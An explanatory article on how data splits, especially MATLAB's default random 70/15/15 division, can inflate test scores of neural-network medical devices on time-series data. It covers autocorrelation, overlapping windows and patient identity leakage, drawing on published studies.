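# Validating neural-network medical devices on time-series data: held-out test sets, the 70/15/15 split and data leakage

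## The three-way split and where 70/15/15 comes from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a developer fits to examples instead of setting by hand. Many medical devices now contain one, and a good share of them work on time-series data, which are signals that a sensor records over time, such as the heart's electrical activity (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), brain waves, the pulse wave at the wrist, or glucose under the skin. Before selling such a device, its maker needs to estimate how often it will be right on people whose data played no part in its development. The maker usually sets part of the recorded data aside, develops the network on the rest, and then scores it on the part set aside. The meaning of that score depends on how the developer divided the data.

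A hypothetical wearable patch records an ECG and flags abnormal heart rhythms. Sixty patients each wear it for one night, which gives one recording of 8 hours and 20 minutes per patient. The developer cuts every recording into 30-second windows, each of which the network receives as one input. That makes 1,000 windows per patient and 60,000 in all. At 250 measurements a second, each window contains 7,500 numbers. A cardiologist labels each window "abnormal" or "normal". The network turns the 7,500 numbers into a single number between 0 and 1, and the device raises a flag when that number passes a threshold, such as 0.5.

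So there are 60,000 labelled examples, but only 60 people. The customer who will one day wear the patch is a 61st.

### What each of the three sets does

The developer fits the network's weights on the training set. For each window, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the cardiologist's label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many passes through the data.

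A low error at the end of training is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data, because a network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples without capturing anything that holds for other data. This is called overfitting. MathWorks' *Improve Shallow Neural Network Generalization and Avoid Overfitting*, a help page from the maker of the computing program MATLAB, shows it with a small network fitted to noisy measurements of a sine wave. The fitted curve runs through nearly every measurement, so it reproduces the noise too, and it strays from the true wave between measurements.

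Developers use the validation set to detect overfitting during training. After each pass, the program also computes the error on the validation windows, but doesn't use it to adjust the weights. The training and validation errors normally both fall at first. Once the network begins to fit noise, the validation error rises while the training error keeps falling. The program waits for a fixed number of checks in case the rise is temporary, then stops training and returns the weights that gave the lowest validation error. This method is called early stopping, and MathWorks' *Early Stopping* (2005) already divides the data into three subsets for it. Developers also use the validation set to make other choices, such as the number of layers or the length of the window.

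MathWorks' *Shallow Neural Network Time-Series Prediction and Modeling* describes a network that predicts the acidity of a tank from the flow of acid and base into it. Training stopped after six checks in a row without improvement. The lowest validation error was 0.0097, on pass 34. The tutorial's script then prints an error of 0.0042 for the whole series, 70% of which the network had trained on. This is only one example, but as expected, the error is lower when the training data is included, in this case by more than half.

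The validation score is itself a little flattering, since the program picked the stopping point precisely because the network did well there. Hence the test set, which should influence neither the weights nor any choice about them. MathWorks' wording is looser than that. Its help page keeps the test error out of training but suggests using it to compare different models, and a developer who then picks the winner has made the test set part of development. An answer on the company's user forum, in *Custom performance vectors for neural network training*, is stricter: use the test set once, and repartition the data if the result sends you back to the drawing board. (How much harm repeated use does is a matter of statistics, and depends on the size of the test set.)

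### The numbers that come out

Suppose the test set holds 9,000 windows and the patch, with its threshold at 0.5, does this:

| Cardiologist's label | Flag | No flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Normal | 405 | 7,695 | 8,100 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the device classifies correctly, 8,415 out of 9,000, or 93.5%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal windows that it flags, 720 out of 900, or 80%. Specificity is the share of normal windows that it does not flag, 7,695 out of 8,100, or 95%.

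Accuracy overstates a device's performance when one class is rare. A broken patch that never raised a flag would be 90% accurate here. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the shares correctly classified in each class. It is 87.5% for the working patch and 50% for the broken one.

All of these depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the device catch more abnormal windows but also raise more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the network gives a random abnormal window a higher number than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 900 abnormal and 8,100 normal windows, the AUROC is the share of the 7.29 million possible pairs that the network ranks correctly, with ties counting half. A threshold must still be chosen, and a device with an excellent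 AUROC can still raise far too many false alarms in use.

Every figure here counts windows. The 900 abnormal ones might come from nine patients or from two, and the table would look the same.

### Two meanings of "validation"

For a device regulator, "validation" means much more than using a set of windows for early stopping. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on what makers should submit, notes that AI developers often use the word for tuning a model, and asks them not to do so in submissions. FDA groups training, tuning and what developers call internal testing under "development", and reserves "test data" for data used to check the device afterwards. A maker who writes "we validated the network on 9,000 windows" may mean that those windows determined when training stopped, or that nobody touched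 them until the end, which would be much stronger evidence.

In the regulatory sense, device validation is evidence that the finished device meets its intended use. The old Quality System Regulation, the US rules on how companies design and manufacture devices, defined validation at 21 CFR 820.3(z) as objective evidence that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of those rules with the international standard ISO 13485 from 2 February 2026. The current text, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), does not define validation itself but applies the definitions in ISO 13485 and in Clause 3 of a companion standard, ISO 9000. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, takes its definition from ISO 9000 and describes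 validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that the requirements for a particular intended use "have been fulfilled".

The difference between "can be consistently fulfilled" and "have been fulfilled" is weak evidence of a change in the requirements, since FDA maintains that they remain substantially the same although some terms differ. Read literally, the first phrase refers to how the device will keep performing and the second to what its maker has already shown. FDA had also proposed definitions of "design validation" and "process validation", but dropped both because, it said, other terms in the standards already cover them. The draft AI guidance still cites the withdrawn paragraph 820.3(z). FDA promised in a footnote to update such references, but still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026.

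Under either wording, the patch must be validated for its intended use, which is flagging abnormal rhythms in new wearers. A low-risk classification would not exempt its maker, because the current regulation applies the standard's design and development requirements even to devices in the lowest class if they are automated with software. A test score can be part of the evidence, but how much it counts depends on whether the test windows resemble the intended use, and that depends on how the data were split.

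### A software default

One identifiable source of the 70/15/15 ratio is MATLAB, which has long been a common tool for biomedical signals. According to MathWorks' *Divide Data for Optimal Neural Network Training*, MATLAB's neural-network toolbox normally divides the data automatically when a user trains a network. By default, it randomly assigns 70% of the data to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. MathWorks does not explain there how it arrived at these numbers.

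The 70/15/15 split was apparently not always the default. In *setting input data division ratio* (2011), a user gave the default as 60/20/20 and asked how to get 70/15/15 instead. MathWorks' help page on overfitting still has examples in which a call without any ratios produces 60/20/20. By 2015 the default had changed. In *dividing the data in neural network*, the forum regular Greg Heath told khalifa (2015), who was modelling an oil reservoir, that the default was 0.7/0.15/0.15 and added, "This is usually good enough."

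A default ratio can become popular because it takes no effort to use and nobody questions it, but a study that reports 70/15/15 may not have got it from the default. Researchers also copy ratios from earlier papers or pick round numbers that leave most of the data for training. The source is clear only when a study names the toolbox and the division function.

The toolbox has four such functions. Applied to a single recording of 100 windows, numbered in order of time, they do the following:

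| Function | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `dividerand` (random, the default) | any 70 windows | any 15 | any 15 |
| `divideblock` (contiguous blocks) | 1 to 70 | 71 to 85 | 86 to 100 |
| `divideint` (interleaved) | about 14 in every 20 | about 3 in every 20 | about 3 in every 20 |
| `divideind` (by index) | those the developer lists | those the developer lists | those the developer lists |

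With `dividerand`, a test window that is not at either end of the recording has a training window beside it about 92% of the time. Interleaving, which MathWorks compares to dealing a deck of cards, spreads the sets even more evenly, so no test window is far from a training window. This closeness matters because neighbouring windows of a physiological signal tend to look alike. `divideblock` keeps the sets apart except at two borders, and because the training windows come first, the split is chronological, with training data preceding test data in time. `divideind` splits the windows according to a list that the developer must supply. MathWorks' *divideblock* gives the same default ratios of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so a developer who switches from random windows to blocks can still report "70/15/15".

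MathWorks' time-series tutorial uses the default random split. Its acidity data are one continuous series of 2,001 time steps, and the network predicts each value from the four before it. A random split scatters the test steps among the training steps, so the network has usually trained on the values just before and after the one it must predict. This is harmless in a software tutorial, but not when developers copy it to validate a medical device.

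MathWorks plans to remove all four division functions in a future release, according to its *Transition Legacy Neural Network Code to dlnetwork Workflows*. Its *dividerand* reference page for the 2026b release already marks that function "To be removed".

### What the ratio leaves open

Random division is a perfectly good method under one assumption: the examples are independent draws from one population, and the device will meet further draws from that same population. Write f for the trained network, L for the error on one example, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ) for the m test examples with their labels. Then

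E[ (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ] = E[ L(f(x), y) ],

where (x, y) on the right is the next example that the device will meet. In words, the average test error is neither too high nor too low, apart from chance. The equation holds because f depends only on the training and validation examples, and under independence those carry no information about which test examples will turn up.

ECG windows, by contrast, come in two stages. First a patient enters the study, then the patch records 1,000 windows from that patient. These windows share the same heart, body, patch position and night. If the developer splits the windows at random, the test set contains windows from patients the network has already trained on, and the score estimates performance on more windows from the same 60 nights. The intended use calls for the error on a new patient, which is usually higher.

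The same assumption underlies a MathWorks rule of thumb that a network with far fewer weights than training points has little or no chance of overfitting. A network with 5,000 weights looks safe if it has 42,000 training windows, but less safe if those windows come from only 42 patients.

Even within MATLAB, what the ratio divides depends on a setting called `divideMode`. According to an answer in the forum thread *What is the difference between 'divideblock' and 'divideint'?*, the default is to divide samples for static networks, which have no memory of earlier inputs, and time steps for dynamic networks, which do. Neither default divides the data by patient. If windows 1 to 1,000 belong to one person, the developer has to build that grouping into the indices.

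For the 60 patients, then, "70/15/15" fits at least three different experiments:

| What the developer divides | Training | Validation | Test | Test patients absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows, at random | 42,000 windows, 60 patients | 9,000 windows, 60 patients | 9,000 windows, 60 patients | 0 |
| Each recording, in order of time | first 700 windows of all 60 patients | next 150 of all 60 | last 150 of all 60 | 0 |
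| Patients | 42,000 windows, 42 patients | 9,000 windows, 9 patients | 9,000 windows, 9 patients | 9 |

The two rows have exactly the same window counts. In the top row, which splits windows at random, each patient contributes about 700 windows to the training set and about 150 each to the validation and test sets, and there is effectively no chance that any patient is missing from the training set. Only the patient-wise split in the bottom row tests the network on patients it wasn't trained on.

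A developer can produce the bottom row by luck. If the file lists windows in patient order, `divideblock` cuts it after window 42,000, exactly between patients 42 and 43. If the recordings differed in length, the cut would usually fall partway through a patient's recording.

Splitting by patient also makes it harder to match the intended ratio than splitting by window, because there are fewer units to divide. According to the forum thread on performance vectors, MATLAB rounds the test and validation shares to whole numbers and leaves the remainder for training. This doesn't change a split of 60,000 windows, but in a study of ten patients, 15% is 1.5 patients, which rounds up to two for each of the smaller sets, so a nominal 70/15/15 split becomes 60/20/20.

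## Why neighbouring windows inflate test scores

When all 60 patients appear in all three sets, a network can score higher by recognising the patient. But a random window split would inflate the test score even with only one patient, because neighbouring windows resemble each other.

### Autocorrelation

Statisticians measure this resemblance by autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with itself a given time later. For a series x whose mean and variance stay constant, the autocorrelation at a lag of k steps is

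ρ(k) = Cov(xₜ, xₜ₊ₖ) / Var(xₜ).

A value near 1 means that x changes little over k steps compared with how much it varies overall. If the value is 0, knowing x now does not improve a linear prediction of x k steps later.

An ECG trace rises and falls with every heartbeat, so its autocorrelation at a lag of half a second can be low or even negative. The quantities that matter for splitting change slowly from one window to the next, such as the heart rate, the height of the waves, the wearer's posture and the contact between electrode and skin. Labels often change slowly too. A ten-minute episode of abnormal rhythm covers 20 windows in a row.

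A random 70/15/15 split leaves almost every test window close to a training window. Each neighbour of a test window has a 30% chance of falling outside the training set, so the chance that at least one of the two is in the training set is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. (The earlier figure of 92% was for a recording of 100 windows, where the test window takes up one of the 30 places outside training.) The chance that at least one of the four windows within two steps is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or more than 99%. For the patch, this means that nearly every test window has a training window that starts within a minute of it.

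Neighbouring windows inflate the test score only if the network can match a test window to its neighbours in the training set and those neighbours' labels are a good guide to the test window's label. The first condition requires something in the signal that changes slowly, and the second requires labels that change slowly.

### Overlapping windows

Many developers bring the windows closer still by letting them overlap. This yields more training examples and makes it less likely that a short event falls across the edge of a window. If each window has L samples and a new one starts every s samples, two successive windows have L − s samples in common, which is a share of

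(L − s) / L,

or zero if s is at least L. The patch's windows have 7,500 samples and start 7,500 samples apart, so they share nothing. If the developer started a new window every second instead, s would be 250 and successive windows would share 96.7% of their samples. The 60 nights would then yield about 1.8 million windows instead of 60,000, without a single extra heartbeat. Each window would overlap with 29 others on either side, and a random split would practically never leave a test window without an overlapping training window.

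Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab measured this effect in an early study, *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019). They trained several kinds of model to identify 33 fitness exercises from motion-sensor data on 17 people, and compared two forms of cross-validation, in which each part of the data is held out once for testing. One form assigned windows at random to ten parts, and the other held out one person at a time. The random form inflated the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, by about 10%, and by 16% when the windows overlapped.

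Part of that gap must come from models recognising the person, since holding out a person removes that advantage as well as the closeness in time between training and test windows. The effect of overlap is easier to isolate. When Dehghani and colleagues switched from separate to overlapping windows, the random-split scores of two of their four methods rose by about 10% on average, while the scores on held-out people stayed the same.

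Window length provides more evidence. Each overlapping window started 0.2 seconds after the previous one, whatever its length, so by the formula neighbouring windows shared 20% of their data at the shortest length (0.25 seconds) and 97% at the longest (7 seconds). As the windows got longer, the scores of those two methods fell with separate windows but rose with overlapping windows and a random split. A developer who chose the window length by the scores from overlapping windows would have picked long windows mainly because they overlap more.

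Overlap raised the scores of nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar training windows, and decision trees, which can fit small groups of examples closely. The other two methods, naive Bayes and nearest centroid, reduce each class to a few summary numbers and scored about the same with or without overlap. So the inflation seems to require a model flexible enough to store individual windows, as neural networks usually are.

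Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested a wider range of steps with neural networks. They used non-medical data, carrying smartphones through a historic silver mine and training networks to identify which of 95 location classes each window of magnetic readings came from. As with the patch, the recordings were long, the windows were short, and neighbouring windows usually had the same label. At the extreme setting, 700-sample windows started one sample apart, so successive windows shared 99.86% of their samples.

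The networks were scored by precision, the share of predictions of a location that were correct, averaged over all locations. Across 1,306 runs with random splits, precision rose with overlap (rank correlation 0.39). In a second mine, where overlap ranged only from 99% to 99.86%, the rank correlation was 0.18 over 1,185 runs.

Pairs of runs that differed only in the step are better evidence, because the 1,306 runs also differed in many other settings:

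| Change in step | Pairs of runs | Median loss of precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2 samples to 20 | 43 | 0.042 |
| From 2 samples to 100 | 14 | 0.256 |

Not all of this loss comes from leakage. A step of 100 instead of 2 also leaves the network with about a fiftieth of the training windows, so it may have learned less. To check the effect of having fewer windows, Platte and colleagues increased the step from 1 to 2, which changed median precision on unseen phones and unseen people by at most 0.011. But that only halves the training set, so it remains unclear how much of the 0.256 comes from leakage.

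Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations under all three splits. The median precision was 0.992 on random windows, 0.797 on an unseen phone and 0.532 on an unseen person with an unseen phone. The random split was also a poor guide to which network to choose. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on random windows, those with higher scores tended to do worse on an unseen phone (rank correlation −0.56) and on an unseen person with an unseen phone (−0.65).

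### A clock in the signal

Neighbouring windows can inflate a score even if they share no samples. Suppose the patch's developer also wants to estimate body temperature through the night, but the ECG carries no information about temperature. As the night goes on, the gel under the electrode dries and the baseline of the trace rises steadily, so its level shows when in the night a window was recorded.

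Take one patient's 1,000 windows, split at random, and a network that does nothing except find the training window with the closest baseline and return its temperature. Write yₜ for the temperature in window t, scaled so that its variance is 1, and let the temperatures of neighbouring windows correlate at 0.95. The mean squared error from copying a neighbour is

E[(yₜ − yₜ₊₁)²] = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.10.

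R-squared, the share of the variance that a model accounts for, is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the variance, or 0.90. About 9% of test windows have no training window right beside them, so the model must copy from one further away. This lowers R-squared to roughly 0.89 if the correlation falls by the same factor with every step. Most readers would take such a score as good evidence that body temperature can be estimated from the ECG.

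A contiguous split gives a very different result. If the network trains on windows 1 to 700 and is tested on windows 851 to 1,000, every test baseline is higher than any in training, so the closest training window is always number 700. It is at least 151 steps away, where the correlation is at most 0.95¹⁵¹, or less than 0.001. Copying its temperature gives a mean squared error of about 2 and an R-squared of about −1. Always predicting the patient's average would do better, with an R-squared of 0, and no network could be expected to improve on that here.

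Copying a neighbour's label also works when the labels are "abnormal" and "normal". If 10% of windows are abnormal and neighbouring labels again correlate at 0.95, this gives a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, compared with 80% and 95% for the hypothetical patch that analysed the ECG.

Xu, Wang and colleagues created this situation with real equipment in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024). They put 64-electrode caps for recording brain waves (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) on ten watermelons and recorded from each for more than an hour. A watermelon has no brain activity, so any pattern in the signal must come from the electrodes, the fruit or the surroundings. They then cut the recordings into stretches and labelled each one, following the timetables of published experiments on emotion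 and on the direction of a listener's attention. They did the same with recordings of ten people listening to speech, where the labels were again unrelated to what the person was doing.

| Recordings and borrowed timetable | Guessing | Windows split at random | Each stretch kept in one set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermelons, emotion | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% |
| Watermelons, attention | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% |
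| People, emotion | 25% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| People, attention | 50% | 93.3% | 59.3% |

Keeping each stretch within a single set removed the whole effect in three of the four cases. In the fourth, accuracy stayed about two standard errors above guessing, perhaps by chance or because the stretches still resembled each other.

Each label covers a whole stretch, so a network that identifies the stretch also gets the label right. Given half a second of watermelon recording, a simple network picked the right stretch out of 40 about 89% of the time. In another test, Xu and colleagues left six random stretches out of training. The network assigned about 79% of the windows from these to a stretch next to the true one in time, as one would expect if it was using the signal to tell when each window was recorded.

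The watermelon results bear on a dispute about whether networks can identify from brain waves what kind of picture someone is looking at. One team reported 82.9% accuracy for 40 kinds of picture after showing all the pictures of each kind together in a block. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to chance. Palazzo and colleagues objected that random order might tire people and weaken their responses, and argued that filtering out slow drift could reduce the temporal correlation. Fatigue can't explain the watermelon results, and Xu and colleagues still got high accuracy from any frequency band. They also cite earlier work in which the strength of human brain rhythms stayed correlated for several hundred seconds. These correlations occupy the same frequencies as the brain's responses to pictures, so a filter can't remove them without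 also removing the responses. We therefore can't tell from the original network's score whether it used the pictures.

Cutting each recording into more windows inflates test scores further. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, sorted EEG trials from a public emotion dataset into two classes. Ordinary cross-validation gave about 53% accuracy with one window per trial, over 90% with six and nearly 100% with 60. When they kept all windows from a trial in the same fold, accuracy stayed around 52% regardless of the number of windows. They saw a similar pattern in randomly labelled recordings from a watermelon.

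In other data, the relevant unit of time can be a day. In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2024) trained a model to recognise household activities from motion and door sensors in one home. Each window held 30 sensor events and started one event after the previous window, so successive windows shared 29 events. Balanced accuracy was 93.5% when windows were assigned randomly and 55.6% when all windows from one date stayed together. For two rare activities, taking the morning and the evening medicine, accuracy fell from at least 88% to under 10%. Both tests used the same home, so the gap has little to do with testing on new people. The inputs also included the hour and the day of the week, so the model could place a window in time without any drift.

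Extra inputs can help a network identify when a window was recorded. In the second mine, Platte and colleagues gave some networks the phone's tilt and heading as well as the magnetic field. This raised median precision by 0.010 on random windows but lowered it by 0.202 on an unseen phone and by 0.174 on an unseen person. The way someone held the phone probably helped the networks place a window within that walk, but was misleading on any other.

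### Filling in versus forecasting

The score from a random window split does measure something real, namely how well a network fills in gaps in a recording when it already has most of the answers. That is much easier than forecasting. A first-order autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the previous one plus a random shock, shows by how much:

xₜ = 0.95 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

If x has a variance of 1, the shocks e have a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. When both neighbours are known, the best guess for xₜ is almost exactly their average, and the variance of the error is (1 − 0.95²) / (1 + 0.95²) = 0.05. When the last known value lies h steps back, the best guess is that value multiplied by 0.95ʰ, and the error variance is 1 − 0.95²ʰ. With 30-second windows, this gives:

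| What is known | Error variance | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both neighbours | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The value just before | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The value 10 steps (5 minutes) before | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| The value 60 steps (30 minutes) before | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every row gives the best possible prediction for the same series. A better network can't close the gap between 0.95 on random windows and 0.36 five minutes ahead, because the earlier data doesn't contain the information needed to predict that far ahead more accurately.

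Whether the random split is wrong therefore depends on what the device is for. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict how small drones move, distinguishes interpolation tasks, for which random folds may be suitable, from forecasting tasks, many of which need test data in blocks or from a later time. A medical example of interpolation would be software that labels the rest of a night's recording after a cardiologist has labelled a random 70% of the windows. Random windows would be a fair test of that software, but not of a device for new wearers of the patch, whose recordings have no cardiologist's labels at all.

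Splitting a recording into blocks removes most of the advantage of close neighbours, but some remains at the borders between blocks. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured the effect of cutting the windows before dividing the data, which allows a window in one set to contain values from another. In ten-fold cross-validation, this lowered a forecasting network's typical error from 2.0868 to 1.6841 (19%). The effect was smaller with a single division into two or three sets. That makes sense if the sets are blocks in time, because a single division creates only one or two borders, while ten-fold cross-validation tests on ten blocks, most of which have a border at each end. Developers can deal with leakage at the borders by leaving a gap between the sets, which means discarding that stretch of the recording.

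### When a random split is valid

There is a respectable case for random splits of time series. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. In their experiments it even compared well with testing on the end of the series, which is the usual alternative. The models have the form

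yₜ = g(yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₚ) + εₜ,

where g can be a neural network. "Purely autoregressive" means that the only inputs are earlier values of the series that the model predicts. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), which introduced software for the method, accordingly limits it to models whose predictors are lagged values of the response. "Uncorrelated errors" means that the model's error at one time step is no linear guide to its error at another.

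In the temperature example, the ECG explained none of the temperature, so the error (the unexplained part) was the temperature itself, which correlated at 0.95 between neighbours. Copying a neighbour's label therefore helped a lot. In an autoregressive series with the right g, the error is only the shock εₜ, and the shocks at neighbouring steps don't help to predict it, even though the inputs overlap heavily. With p = 4, for example, successive sets of inputs share three of their four values, or 75%. A high overlap is therefore a warning sign, but whether neighbours reveal the answer depends on the correlation of the errors.

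In practice, the condition requires a model rich enough to capture the dependence in the series, because a model that is too simple leaves some of the pattern in its errors. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that the condition holds especially for models that overfit. Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, describe a function that checks for leftover pattern with the Ljung-Box test. The test measures whether the autocorrelations of the errors over many lags are jointly larger than chance would produce. If they are, the cross-validated error may be too low, and the documentation advises against using it.

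Cross-validation may be biased even when the errors are uncorrelated. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, points out that the shock at step t becomes part of yₜ, which is then used to predict yₜ₊₁. If step t is in the test set and step t + 1 is in the training set, the model is fitted partly on data affected by the shock it is then tested on. In general this biases the estimate, and since the bias can differ between models, it can also change which model scores best. The bias approaches zero as the series gets longer. Lusompa doesn't quantify it, so it is hard to say how much it would matter for a recording of, say, 1,000 windows. For small samples, Lusompa suggests cross-validation in blocks.

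The patch doesn't meet the condition. It predicts a cardiologist's label from ECG samples, so it isn't an autoregressive model. Its errors are also likely to occur in consecutive windows. If an electrode comes loose, for example, the patch may raise false alarms for the next twenty windows.

A glucose sensor that forecasts from its own past readings comes closer, because its inputs are earlier values of what it predicts. But if it takes a reading every five minutes and forecasts half an hour, or six readings, ahead, two successive forecasts share five of the six unpredictable changes in glucose that each one misses. Their errors are therefore correlated even if the model is perfect. If glucose moved as a pure random walk, the correlation would be 5/6, or 0.83. A meal that isn't among the device's inputs would also push several readings in a row above the forecast.

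A developer checking a device's errors should compute them on a block of recording well away from the training data. The check can miss the problem if the windows are chosen at random. Suppose the temperature network always copies the temperature from the window just before, and temperature follows the autoregressive series above. Its errors are then the differences between successive temperatures. Neighbouring differences correlate at only −0.025, so the errors look almost independent even though the network has learned nothing about temperature from the ECG.

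## When a network recognises the patient instead of the disease

Leaving a gap between the sets keeps neighbouring windows apart, but it doesn't prevent leakage when all of a patient's windows have the same label. Suppose the maker of the patch wants a second device, which diagnoses a lasting heart disease from the same 60 recordings. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so all 1,000 of that patient's windows get the same label. A random window split puts about 700 of them in the training set, labelled with the diagnosis. The network can then classify the patient's 150 or so test windows by recognising the patient, because any of the 700 training windows gives the diagnosis, not only one recorded just before the test window.

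Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues call this identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019). A network can reach a high test score without learning anything about the disease, and the score then doesn't show how accurate it will be on a new patient. Splitting each recording in order of time doesn't help, however long the gap between the sets, because all 60 patients are still in all three sets.

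### Four people and their walking speed

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with an imaginary study of four people. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and the other at 0.4. The remaining two have Parkinson's disease, and one always walks at 0.6 and the other at 0.2. A program has to tell who has the disease from walking speed alone, using ten measurements of each person.

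Suppose the developer holds out one measurement of the fast healthy person. The training set still contains nine measurements of exactly 1.0, all labelled healthy, so the program classifies the held-out one correctly. It also classifies a held-out measurement of the slow healthy person correctly, since nobody with Parkinson's disease in this study walks at 0.4, and its accuracy is therefore 100%.

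Now the developer holds out one person at a time. The healthy people are faster on average, so the program looks for a cut-off speed. Without the slow healthy person, the other three suggest a cut-off somewhere between 0.6 and 1.0, and 0.4 falls on the wrong side of it. Without the fast patient, they suggest a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.6 falls on the wrong side too. That leaves at best the fastest and the slowest person, for an accuracy of about 50%. (A program that copied the label of whoever walks at the closest speed would get all four wrong.)

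Each result is correct for a different question. The program can tell these four people apart, but it can infer almost nothing about a fifth person from walking speed.

### What the network can learn about a person

To find out when this matters, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients. Each window consists of ten features, which are numbers computed from the signal, such as the highest heart rate in the window. The value of feature n in window r from person s is

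y(s, r, n) = a·β(s) + b·u(s, n) + c·v(s, r, n) + d·ε(n).

| Term | What it stands for | How it varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a·β(s) | The disease: β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people | Fixed for each person |
| b·u(s, n) | Whatever else is peculiar to the person | Random, drawn once per person and feature |
| c·v(s, r, n) | Changes from one window to the next | Random, drawn anew for every window |
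| d·ε(n) | The general level of the feature | The same for everybody |

The simulation set a to 0.5, so patients and healthy people differ by 1 on average in every feature, and d to 0.1. It varied b and c between 0 and 2 and the number of people between 4 and 32, with 100 windows from each person. The model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Half of the data went into training and half into testing, split either by window or by person. The simulation also generated ten new people on whom to measure the true error, which real studies can rarely do. The error from splitting by person stayed close to the true error, while the error from splitting by window was far too low.

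The formula makes it possible to work out how large the effect can get. Take b = 2 and c = 1. When a window comes from a new person, the model has no way of knowing u, so u is just more noise. The best possible rule then classifies a share of

Φ( a√10 / √(b² + c²) ) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

of windows correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the model has trained on other windows from the same person, u is no longer noise. It is the very thing that identifies the person. A patient and a healthy person lie about √(10 × (2b² + 4a²)) = 9.5 apart in the space of the ten features, while the windows of one person scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of only 1 in each direction. A flexible model will almost never mix the two people up, so the random split gives nearly 100%.

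This also explains why the bias shrinks as patients are added. Four people form four pairs of one patient and one healthy person, while 32 people form 256. The closest of those 256 pairs will typically be only about 4 apart, so the model confuses some of their windows. With enough people, the windows of the sick and the healthy overlap everywhere, and recognising a person becomes hard. Adding people also gives a model trained on a patient-wise split more people to learn the disease from, which can lower the true error. In the simulation, the gap was largest with the fewest people, but the random split was still too optimistic with 32.

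Saeb and colleagues also used real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone during six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. They split the recordings into 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds each. With a random split, the error was about 2% regardless of how many people they included. With a patient-wise split, it was 27% when the model trained on one person and was tested on another, 9% when it trained on half of the 30, and about 7% when it trained on 29 people and was tested on the one left out, for each person in turn.

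Everyone in that dataset did all six activities, so recognising a person doesn't reveal the label. The advantage of the random split must come from something else, such as having examples of how the same person climbs stairs, or the closeness in time described earlier. That may be why the advantage was only about five percentage points with 30 people. Recognising the patient helps a network much more when the label is a diagnosis, because a patient's recordings usually all share the same one.

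### Diagnoses from brain waves

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much better a network scores when it can recognise the patient. They used data from a memory clinic in California on 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 controls. The controls also had memory complaints, but the clinic's specialists found no evidence of impairment. Each person sat with open eyes for five minutes while 19 electrodes recorded the EEG. Cutting each recording into separate 2-second windows gives about 150 per person, or about 14,700 in all.

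Brookshire and colleagues copied their neural network's design from a published study of Parkinson's disease and trained it for a fixed 70 passes, so they made no choices that could have leaked information from the test set. The network was 99.8% accurate (95% confidence interval 99.1% to 100.0%) when windows were assigned at random, but only 53.0% accurate (43.1% to 64.8%), no better than chance, when whole people were held out.

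It doesn't follow that brain waves contain no information about Alzheimer's disease. A network designed for this task might have done better, and telling dementia patients from other visitors to a memory clinic is harder than telling them from healthy volunteers. In one respect, though, the test was easier than it should have been, because the controls were ten years younger on average (63.9 against 73.9). A network could have beaten guessing just by picking up signs of age. This one apparently didn't manage even that, and a reader of the random-split result would have taken it for a nearly perfect diagnostic test. (Their second experiment, on seizures, showed a smaller gap.)

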